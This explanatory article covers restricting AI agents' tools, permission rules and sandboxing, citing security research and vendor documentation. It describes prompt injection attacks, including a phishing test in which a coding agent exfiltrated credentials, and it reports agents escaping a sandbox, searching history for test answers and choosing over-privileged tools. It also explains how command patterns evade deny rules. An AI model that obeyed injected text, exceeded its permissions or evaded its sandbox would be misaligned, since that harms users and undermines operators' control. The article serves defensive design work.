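# Restricting AI agents' tools and actions by default, and sandboxing agents that write code

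## Why agents start with few permissions

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result as it works towards a goal. A chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence, which does harm only if a person reads it and acts on it. An agent can delete files, send email, spend money or put new code on a live website, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them.

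Engineers have two main ways of limiting that harm. One is to restrict the agent's tools and actions by default, so that the software around the agent blocks everything except what someone has expressly allowed. The other is to run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what running code can reach. Security engineers worked out the underlying principles for ordinary programs decades ago, and most of them apply to agents too. They are harder to apply to agents, though, because an ordinary program does a fixed job, while nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need.

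### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call to fetch information or change something, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database query or an email sender. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives it descriptions of the tools, carries out its calls and applies the rules. People in the field usually describe an agent as a model plus a harness, but they still disagree about exactly what these terms cover, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) shows.

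*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses tools. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tool definitions. The shell tool's definition has a name, a short description, and fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as "shell" with a command that prints a project's introductory file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls before the final message.

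According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the technical documentation for its Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It outputs a structured request, which other software handles. For most tools, that software belongs to the developer, who can make it refuse requests. For a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the call, and the developer's main decision is whether to enable the tool beforehand. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that security has to be enforced between the request and its execution, for harmless-looking reads as well as writes. A rule the harness enforces at that point holds whatever the model writes, while a prompt telling the agent to leave the customer database alone works only as far as the model follows it.

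### An agent for an online shop

Suppose the developers of an online shop want an agent to fix bugs in the shop's code, such as one that lets customers apply a discount code twice. The agent only needs permission to read the repository (the shared store of the shop's code and its history), run the tests, propose changes for a developer to accept, and sometimes install packages of other people's code.

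With more permissions, an agent could look up a failed order in the customer database, put a fix on the live site on a Saturday night, and email the customer. Each added permission saves someone a few minutes, and the usual way of setting up agents makes permissions easy to add. According to *PRISM* (2026), a paper on cutting down agents' tool privileges, mainstream systems grant authorisation once per session and give the model every tool from every connected server. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

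With the first four permissions, the agent can spoil its working copy, propose a bad change and, if its network connection is open, leak the source code. With all seven, it can also publish every customer's address, take the shop offline and email thousands of people. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, whatever the cause.

### Three causes of harm

*How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineering account of what worked and what failed in its own agents, divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack, all of which could affect the shop.

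A developer in a hurry might tell an agent to delete the old test orders, forgetting that the agent is connected to the live database. The agent would follow the instruction and delete orders from the live database.

The model itself may also be at fault. It may misread the task, or find a route to the goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding such routes, so better models alone don't remove the risk.

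In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text an agent will read, to divert the agent from its user's purpose. For example, a stranger might file a bug report containing an instruction for any agent that reads it to email out the customer list.

In practice the causes overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into starting the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step instructed the agent to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker wrote the instructions, but a legitimate user entered them, so a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes could not have caught them. The company concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials file out of reach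 and blocking the outgoing request.

Limiting an agent's access helps even when nobody has correctly identified the cause of a problem. If the shop's agent has no credential for the customer database, it will be refused access whether the attempt results from the careless developer, the inventive model or the stranger with the bug report. But this protects only what the agent can't access. Any of the three can still damage what the agent legitimately works on, including code the shop will eventually run.

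### The chance of a failure and the damage it does

The risk from an agent depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the potential damage keeps growing because agents keep getting more access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

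The more actions an agent takes, the more likely it is to make a serious error. If each action has an independent probability *p* of a serious error, *n* actions all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of one serious error per 1,000 actions, that chance is about 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in a turn soon reaches 1,000 actions, so an error rate that sounds excellent for one action is poor for a month's work.

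The phishing exercise is a good reason to doubt that errors are independent, since the same prompt failed almost every time. Suppose the 1,000 actions come as ten tasks of 100 actions each, and one task in 1,000 goes wrong at every step while the others have no errors. The error rate per action is still one in 1,000, but the chance of seeing any error across the ten tasks drops to about 1%, and a task that goes wrong produces 100 errors in a row. Ten tasks without an error are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than 1,000 independent actions without one.

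The average rate is even less informative when there are attackers, because they choose the input and can try again. Anthropic puts the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7, since succeeded by stronger models, at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make the general point that when a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

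Suppose the worst outcome for the shop costs $500,000 when the agent has all seven permissions, and $500 of a developer's time when it has only the first four and is kept off the open network. The expected loss over 1,000 actions can't exceed the chance of at least one error multiplied by the cost of the worst outcome. That chance is 63% in both cases, because restricting the agent's access doesn't change how often it misreads tasks. The ceiling on expected loss is therefore about $316,000 with full access and $316 with narrow access. To reach the lower ceiling with all seven permissions in place, the error rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 actions to about one in 1.6 million.

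Supervision of an agent, by a person or a second model, stops some bad actions and so lowers the chance of a failure. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions. If it missed the same share of the shop agent's serious errors, the chance of at least one getting through in 1,000 actions would fall from 63% to about 16%. But an error that gets through can still cost $500,000. Limiting what the agent can do reduces that potential loss, so a sensible design uses both methods.

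Restrictions also make agents less useful. When Claude runs code inside the claude.ai chat service, it uses a temporary environment with no access to the user's files. Anthropic observes that this keeps the potential damage minimal but also greatly limits what the agent can accomplish there.

### Where the principles come from

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone could run a possibly untrustworthy program on confidential data without letting it pass the data on. Giving the program only the items it needs isn't sufficient, because it may leak those items through a stored file, the bill it issues, or even its effect on how fast the computer runs. A program that can't call any other program can't leak, but Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical, so people have to find the channels through which data can leak and close or narrow them.

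Two of Lampson's observations fit agents closely. The first is that someone imposes confinement on a program when it runs, and this doesn't require the program to be well behaved. The second is that a program that does its job badly produces wrong output that people can notice, while a leak generally leaves no sign. For example, the shop's tests may catch a bad fix to the discount code, but they won't show that the customer list was copied.

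Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* stated the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should hold only the permissions the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also included fail-safe defaults, an idea they traced to E. Glaser in 1965 and which engineers now usually call deny by default. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule allows it. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something dangerous, which nobody notices in normal use.

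*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes another problem, one that counting permissions doesn't reveal. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had some permissions of its own and others from its user, and it had no way to keep them separate.

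An agent is in much the same position. Surapani and colleagues point out that four parties may be distinct: whoever asked for the task, whatever chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. If a stranger's bug report leads the shop's agent to start a deployment, the hosting service receives a valid credential from the shop and carries out the request.

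### Why agents strain the principles

To apply least privilege, someone must be able to say what the job is. The maker of a phone app knows what it does, can list the permissions it needs, and can let others check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed program to inspect and no developer who knows the task, only a user's request in ordinary language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by now it has read text that outsiders may have written. Clearing its memory before working out the new permissions is safe but loses useful context, while keeping the memory means that untrusted text may influence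 those permissions.

Organisations were poor at limiting permissions even before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. These excess permissions persist because the people and programs holding them mostly never use them. Agents can't be relied on to leave them unused. The same paper cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Having an agent list the permissions it needs doesn't solve the problem either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a result from the AuthBench benchmark that coding agents frequently leave out permissions they need and include ones they don't.

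Permissions are easier to fit to each task for agents than for employees. Companies settled for permissions by role because adjusting a person's access for every task took too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and issue matching permissions. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on a synthetic company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. Limits by role removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by severity, compared with granting everything. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs raised the reduction to 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, against a target of under 10%. Every task was also legitimate, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle attackers who tamper with the task description.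 *PRISM*, which learns roles from records of earlier tasks, had a similar trade-off. It cut the blast radius to 15.9% of its level under full authorisation, and 78.2% of tasks succeeded.

Nobody can yet compute exactly the right permissions for each task, but a missing permission is easier to notice and fix than an extra one. If the shop's agent lacks a permission it needs, the task fails and a developer can add the permission that afternoon. An extra permission causes no failure, so it goes unnoticed until the agent misuses it by mistake or an attacker exploits it. The agent therefore starts on the discount-code bug with only its four permissions. If a later bug involves order data, the developers can give the agent a read-only copy filled with invented customers for that task only. They can wait to grant broader ongoing access until the agent has a record of reliable work.

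## Choosing which tools an agent can see

The shop's developers can sort their permissions by common sense because there are only seven. Most tool lists are longer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that hosts code. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools that work on every repository its user can open, and 16 of those tools can change something. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

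Security engineers call this kind of surplus excessive agency, a term used by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output do damage, whatever caused the output. The root causes it lists are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. For the shop, an email tool on an agent that only fixes code would be excessive functionality. A database tool that can write when it only needs to read has excessive permissions, and an agent that can deploy without asking anyone has excessive autonomy.

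OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth on its 2025 list of risks and third on its 2026 list. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the 2026 edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data, and that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. OWASP's remedy is "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Besides limiting what an agent can access, as least privilege does, least agency limits what it can decide to do alone.

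*The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study of people who build agents, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made the product an agent. A team that removes every risky tool may end up with a chatbot, so it has to work out which tools the job needs.

### Listing and grading the tools

Developers start by listing every action the agent could take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording each tool's owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it. It also warns that approving a familiar service isn't the same as approving everything the service can do. An entry that just says "GitHub" is therefore too broad, because deleting a repository is much riskier than searching issues.

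Documentation is an unreliable source for a list of an agent's tools, because tool descriptions can be incomplete or deliberately misleading. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests which tools an agent has. The program searches the agent's code for tools, writes a prompt meant to trigger each one, runs the agent in a controlled environment and checks the record of the run for the call. It then generates candidates for tools it may have missed and tests those too. Across 500 test agents assembled from a pool of 20 tools, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that the agents didn't have.

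The program also rewrites each tool's description to match the tool's observed behavior. Descriptions go into the model's prompt, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. In one set of tests, such attacks had often led agents to call tools they shouldn't have, but none succeeded after the program rewrote the descriptions.

Lists also go out of date. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises blocking the new action until someone reviews it. If the list names individual actions and the harness denies everything else, it blocks new actions automatically.

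Next, the developers grade each tool by asking how much it can reach, whether they could undo its effects, whether it affects anyone outside the company, and what data it exposes. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses a similar rubric with three tiers. Low-risk tools only read, or change nothing beyond the agent's own working state. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes to the user's things, such as moving a file. High-risk tools take actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders, or transfer value. A borderline tool goes in the higher tier, because grading it too high only adds a check, while grading it too low can expose a dangerous tool. Two people applied the rubric to 100 tools and disagreed about some, including a calendar tool that might move a legal deadline.

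Both this rubric and the default in *AgenTRIM* treat reading as low-risk, which understates the risk. As OpenAI says, reading changes nothing, but a disclosure can't always be undone. The shop's agent could look up every customer without altering any records. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) grades tools on a five-level scale that is better in this respect, because it considers how sensitive the data is as well as the power to change things.

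The developers can now sort the tools. Those that most tasks need, and whose effects the shop can contain, are present from the start. Those that only some tasks need are available on request, for one task at a time. Tools that the job doesn't need, or whose misuse would be too costly, are absent, and nothing the agent asks for during a task can add them. For the bug-fixing agent, the result might look like this:

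| Tool | Reach | Can the shop undo it? | Effect on outsiders | Data exposed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | One repository | Nothing to undo, but a leak is permanent | None | Source code | Present |
| Run the tests | A working copy | Yes, by discarding the copy | None | Source code, invented test data | Present |
| Propose a change | One repository | Yes, by rejecting it | None until a developer accepts it | Nothing new | Present |
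| Install an approved package | A working copy | Yes, by discarding the copy | None | Source code, if the package is malicious | Present |
| Install any other package | A working copy | The copy, yes; a leak, no | None | Source code, at higher risk | On request |
| Query a database of invented customers | A read-only copy | Nothing to undo | None | No real customers | On request |
| Query the customer database | Every customer | A leak is permanent | All customers | Names, addresses, orders | Absent |
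| Deploy to the live site | The whole shop | Partly; lost sales stay lost | All customers | Whatever the new code can read | Absent |
| Email customers | Every customer | No | All customers | Addresses, message contents | Absent |

The database of invented customers is one of the safest tools in the table, but it's only available on request because most bugs don't involve orders, and least privilege depends on need as well as danger. Package installation has two rows because a tool's risk can depend on what the agent does with it. The next section covers rules on a call's arguments.

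### Why leaving a tool out is safer than forbidding it

If the harness leaves a tool out, the agent can't call it, even if the model would have ignored an instruction not to. Iyer and Babu give the example of an email agent that a user asks to summarise a message. If the agent can see tools for sending, forwarding and deleting mail while it reads an attacker's text, the defence depends on the model refusing to misuse them. The summary needs none of those tools, so the harness can remove them without affecting the task.

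This protection works only if the harness rejects calls to unlisted tools, since a model might guess the name of one whose description is merely hidden. There must also be no other way to get the same effect, and a shell often provides one. An agent with a shell, a deployment credential and an open network connection can deploy the shop's site without any tool called "deploy". Even a tool that only runs the tests lets the agent run any code it likes, because the agent can edit the tests. The tool list can't limit what that code does, so the shop also needs a sandbox and careful handling of credentials.

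Leaving powerful tools in view is also risky because agents often pick them needlessly. In ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, 6 of 11 models picked them needlessly in over 30% of cases. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Any of the six is sufficient for the task, so the agent never has to use a higher-privilege one. Two models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then audited the results. The agent gets up to five turns, and lower-privilege tools can fail temporarily for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error.

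The rates ranged from 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the lowest rate, never used an over-privileged tool in business tasks, but did so in 6.0% of coding tasks and 7.1% of infrastructure tasks, the kind of work the shop's agent does.

Tool failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single weaker tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. About nine-tenths of its violations came after it had already tried something weaker. The scoring is strict, since an agent that gives up on weaker tools after two fail still counts as over-privileged if it hasn't tried the third. Some people would do the same, but a dropped connection doesn't justify using an administrator's tool, and connections drop often in real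 systems.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to the prompt, telling the agent to prefer tools with minimal privileges and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. The instructions helped, but less so once the less privileged tools began to fail, which is when they mattered most. General safety training was no more dependable. Training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests cut its harm score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, because the tasks in ToolPrivBench are legitimate and the agent has no reason to refuse them.

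Training aimed at the problem did better. It began with worked examples of choosing tools by privilege, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with weaker tools and penalised moving to stronger ones too early. The rate at which Qwen3-8B chose needlessly powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Of two smaller Qwen models, one ended at 39.7% and the other, trained to reason at length, at 18.9%. Every model kept at least 95.8% of its earlier score on three tests of general ability. Still, a model that takes needless power in 19% of cases shouldn't have unsupervised access to a customer database.

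### Dangerous combinations

Grading tools one at a time misses the harm they can do together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) described the best-known example, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

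Users can assemble this combination without noticing. Willison blames the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. In one attack, GitHub's MCP server supplied all three parts. It could read public issues that anyone might have written, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that published the private data.

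Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The third is broader than Willison's version because it covers injected instructions to delete data as well as to steal it.

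Without further limits, the bug-fixing agent breaks this rule, because it reads strangers' bug reports, has the shop's private source code, and can propose changes and download packages. The shop can restrict the last property by having a developer accept every change and by serving approved packages from its own store. Meta's hypothetical internal coding agent works on production systems with little human involvement, so Meta instead filters what it reads according to who wrote it. That would work badly for the shop, since many of its bug reports come from customers.

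The order in which an agent gains the properties also matters. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then switch to private data, provided it permanently loses its outside connection at the switch. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* has a stricter rule, under which a session that has ever held one of the three properties counts as holding it until the agent's context is discarded, even after the permission is gone. This stops an agent that has read private code from giving up its access and then publishing what it remembers. But the rule also forbids Meta's switch, which looks safe against leaks because the agent has nothing private to send while its connection is open.

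Meta says that following the rule isn't enough. A user may approve a bad action without reading it, and the rule isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes. For example, a developer can tell an agent to delete test orders from the live database without exposing it to any untrusted input.

Splitting the properties between agents may not help either. Suppose the shop adds a second agent that deploys accepted fixes every night and reads only the notes in the repository. On its own, it satisfies Meta's rule because it never reads a stranger's text. But if the bug-fixing agent can write those notes, an instruction in a bug report can pass through them to the second agent, which controls the live site.

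*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to look for such paths. A company draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It then keeps only the arrows whose potential reach exceeds a threshold it has set. An agent's effective authority includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. In the shop, the bug-fixing agent's authority would include deployment.

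Approval rights need the same scrutiny. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, and Parisel's method flags cases where the agent requesting approval can influence the agent deciding. The company then changes permissions until no agent's combined authority is too broad, someone has expressly allowed every arrow, and no forbidden combination remains. It repeats the analysis whenever permissions change. An arrow means only that influence is possible, but the analysis assumes it will happen. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, and it is unknown how many false alarms it would raise in a real one. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. For now, OpenAI's advice to test tools both individually and in combination is probably the most practical.

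### Fixed lists and lists that change at each step

With a fixed list, the agent sees the same tools throughout a task. An agent that has to send one email at the end can therefore see the email tool while it reads untrusted messages at the start. Several newer designs narrow the list as the task proceeds.

*AgenTRIM* filters an agent's tools after the agent proposes its next calls. If the calls are all low-risk, the agent keeps every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it keeps only the tools it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, AgenTRIM postpones the high-risk calls to a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, using only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning. An agent misled by an injection may well propose the harmful tool itself. The filter alone would let that tool through, so protection then depends on the second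 model.

Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 629 variants containing planted instructions. *AgenTRIM* had the lowest attack success rate of the defences they ran and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, both with and without an attack. But it took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost twice as much.

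In Iyer and Babu's method, risk-aware causal gating, every tool has a written contract stating what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Software uses the contracts to plan a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted source has supplied the authorisation. For example, the user might have to confirm an email's recipient before the agent can see the tool that sends it.

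To choose between routes, the software gives each one a score and takes the lowest:

score = number of steps + *λ* × total risk penalty

A low-risk tool has a penalty of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets *λ* according to how much risk it will tolerate. Suppose one route takes four read-only steps and another takes a single deletion. With *λ* at 2, the read-only route scores 4 and the deletion scores 9, so the software chooses the read-only route. With *λ* at 0.5, the deletion scores 3, so the software chooses it instead. But nobody has authorised the deletion, so the gate blocks it and the task fails.

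Iyer and Babu used 182 synthetic tasks to compare ways of choosing which tools an agent can see. Their agent was a simple program that always followed a planted instruction if the tool was visible, which makes it a worst case.

| Tools shown | Medium- or high-risk tools visible per step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
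| Every tool able to run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tools on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Causal gating, *λ* = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |
| Causal gating, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |

Keyword matching hid about nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped none of the attacks, because a tool can be relevant to a request without being safe to show. Tests with seven real language models showed the same pattern as those with the simple program. The models called the attacker's chosen tool in 25% of trials with the shortest-route method and in none with gating.

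The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent can't call a tool that isn't there. It is more useful to know that gating, when properly tuned, reached zero without failing any tasks. At the lower setting, it failed half of the tasks that required an authorised action. The benchmark also gave every task a known goal and a hand-labelled set of tools, which real users' requests lack. The protection fails if an attacker's text can supply the authorisation, for instance because an email can mark its own sender as a confirmed recipient. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once it is properly authorised.

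*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* instead uses a budget to limit permissions. An agent starts with a small set and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing uses up the budget, and the agent can see how much each permission will use. More powerful permissions use more, and so do repeated requests, so an agent that reacts to a string of failures by asking for more permissions soon has to spend much more of its budget on each one. Some combinations, including all three of Meta's properties together, are never available.

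In the paper's example, an agent repairing a failed software build first borrows permission to read the code, then permission to write, and returns both when finished. It holds write access for six minutes and spends 93 units. It would have spent 240 if it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. Nobody has yet tested whether real models would respond to the prices, or how many tasks would fail when the budget ran out.

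A fixed list of tools is probably better for the bug-fixing agent. The job is narrow, and the fixed list already leaves out the three tools that a changing list would mainly hide. A fixed list is also easier to check and adds no delay. Narrowing the list at each step makes more sense when the job requires a dangerous tool, as it would for an agent that answers customers' emails or issues refunds.

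## Setting and enforcing rules for each tool call

Developers need rules about the arguments of a tool call (the values the model fills in when it requests the call) as well as a list of tools, because the same tool can be safe with one argument and dangerous with another. The shop's agent, for example, has to push code, which means uploading its changes to the repository, and one of the arguments is the branch, or line of work, that receives them. If the agent pushes to its own branch, a developer can review the changes before they affect anything. If it pushes to the main branch, the shop may deploy them that night.

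### From proposal to execution

Suppose the agent has fixed the discount-code bug and outputs a request to push the fix to the main branch. Before running the call, the harness checks the tool's name and arguments against its rules. If the rules permitted the call, the harness would run it and return the result to the model. If they required approval, it would wait for a person to decide. Here a rule forbids pushes to the main branch, so the harness returns an error message without running the call.

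The default refusal message in *Progent*, a policy system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. The shop's agent can then push to a branch called "agent/discount-code" and finish the job. But a message like this also encourages the agent to look for other ways to do what the rule forbids, so the rules have to cover those too.

Writing "never push to main" in the prompt would be less dependable than having the harness enforce the rule, because the model reads that instruction along with strangers' bug reports, and its choices can vary from run to run. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the harness allows.

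The harness also has to check every call, a principle security engineers call complete mediation. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with granting a broad credential at the start of a session. By its two-hundredth call, an agent may have read text that nobody had seen when the session began.

### Allow, ask and deny

Most coding agents have three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness get a person's approval first, and a deny rule blocks the call.

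More than one rule can match the same call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows the command that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command. OpenAI's Codex also applies the strictest matching rule.

Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, gives each rule a priority and applies the matching rule with the highest priority, according to *Policy engine* in Google's documentation. This allows exceptions to a ban, but a badly chosen priority can cancel the ban without anyone noticing. Putting deny rules first is less flexible, but mistakes are more likely to cause refusals, which people notice.

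When a call matches no rule, a default applies. TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers, offers three. It recommends "allow" for trusted development work and "deny" for untrusted or live systems, with "ask" as the middle option. Asking only works if somebody is there to answer, so Gemini CLI treats "ask" as "deny" when it runs unattended. The shop should choose "deny", since its agent reads strangers' text and may work overnight.

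### Rules for the bug-fixing agent

The agent has simple allow rules for reading the repository, editing code in its working copy, running the tests and installing approved packages. These five rules need conditions on the arguments:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Push code | The branch name begins with "agent/" | Allow |
| Push code | The branch is "main" | Deny |
| Install a package | The package and version aren't on the approved list | Ask |
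| Query the database of invented customers | The table is "orders" or "discount_codes", the operation is a read, and the call sets a row limit of 100 or less | Allow, for this task only |
| Edit a file | The file contains the agent's rules or the shop's deployment settings | Deny |

The two deny rules are there in case somebody changes the list, since the harness already refuses anything that isn't on it. A developer tired of refusals might allow all pushes, and the deny rule would still protect the main branch.

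The database rule requires the call to set a row limit because a ban on large limits could let through a query with no limit. In Claude Code, for example, a rule about an argument never matches a call that omits the argument.

The limit also applies to each call separately, so an agent that makes 50 queries of 100 rows can read 5,000 rows without breaking the rule. This hardly matters with invented customers, but with real ones the shop would need to keep a running total of rows read.

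The rule is this simple only because the database tool has separate fields for the table, the operation and the row limit. If the tool accepted any SQL query, the harness would have to parse the query to find out which tables it used.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost everything

A shell tool has the same problem, because its main argument is a command written as free text. Suppose a developer adds a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so the rest of the command can be almost any program. It could read every file the agent's account can open, send data over the network, or start other programs that the rules deny. The harness would allow all of this because the command matches the rule.

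Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file rules don't cover a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Rules for programs designed to run other programs have the same weakness. Allowing one exact command, such as the one that runs the shop's tests, is much safer, but that command still runs whatever code the agent has put in the tests.

Rules for simpler programs are also fragile, because there are many ways to write the same command. In one of Anthropic's examples, a pattern meant to restrict a download program to GitHub stops matching if an option comes before the address. A missed match in an allow rule causes an unnecessary prompt or refusal, but in a deny rule it lets the forbidden action through. Claude Code reduces the problem by splitting combined commands and checking each part. Still, Anthropic says a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and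 isn't a security boundary.

### Classifying commands by their consequences

Developers can write rules for the effects of a command instead of for individual programs. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes OATS, which sorts each command into one of 33 classes of consequence, such as editing documentation, reading credentials or deploying code. If a command matches several classes, OATS uses the most severe. If it matches none, OATS treats it as a generic shell command, so it still goes through the check.

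The check classifies each command without using a language model, and the same command always gets the same class within a release. It takes a median of 67.6 milliseconds per call, mostly to start the program, which is fast enough to run before every action. The severity of a class and the agent's record determine whether commands in that class can ever run without approval.

OATS still relies on patterns, so it recognises only some of the ways to write an action. Taneja and Weber tested it on 59 rewritten commands that had the same effects as the originals. It recognised 75% of them, or 52% if each rewriting technique counts equally. It recognised every command that was wrapped in another command, but none of the actions split across several commands, because it checks each command separately.

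The gaps matter more when operators relax the rules. In a live test, OATS held or blocked 170 commands. Letting ordinary shell commands run unattended would have removed 85% of those interruptions, but any dangerous command that OATS misclassified as ordinary would also have run.

Taneja and Weber also studied what agents do with skills, which are folders of instructions that agents can download for particular jobs. The public registry they studied scans skills before publishing them. They had Claude Sonnet 5 follow the documentation of 39 skills. Of the 144 commands it ran, only 2 appeared word for word in the documentation. The agent added options, combined steps or split them up. For 50 of the commands, the documentation contained no example with the same class of consequence.

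Vetting a skill at installation therefore doesn't vet the commands an agent will run. An allowlist of the documented commands would have blocked almost everything the agent did. The study is weaker evidence that the unexpected commands are dangerous, because all 50 were generic shell commands and none was in a more severe class than the documentation had suggested. The study also used only skills that every scanner had rated clean, so it didn't test what happens when someone tries to mislead the agent.

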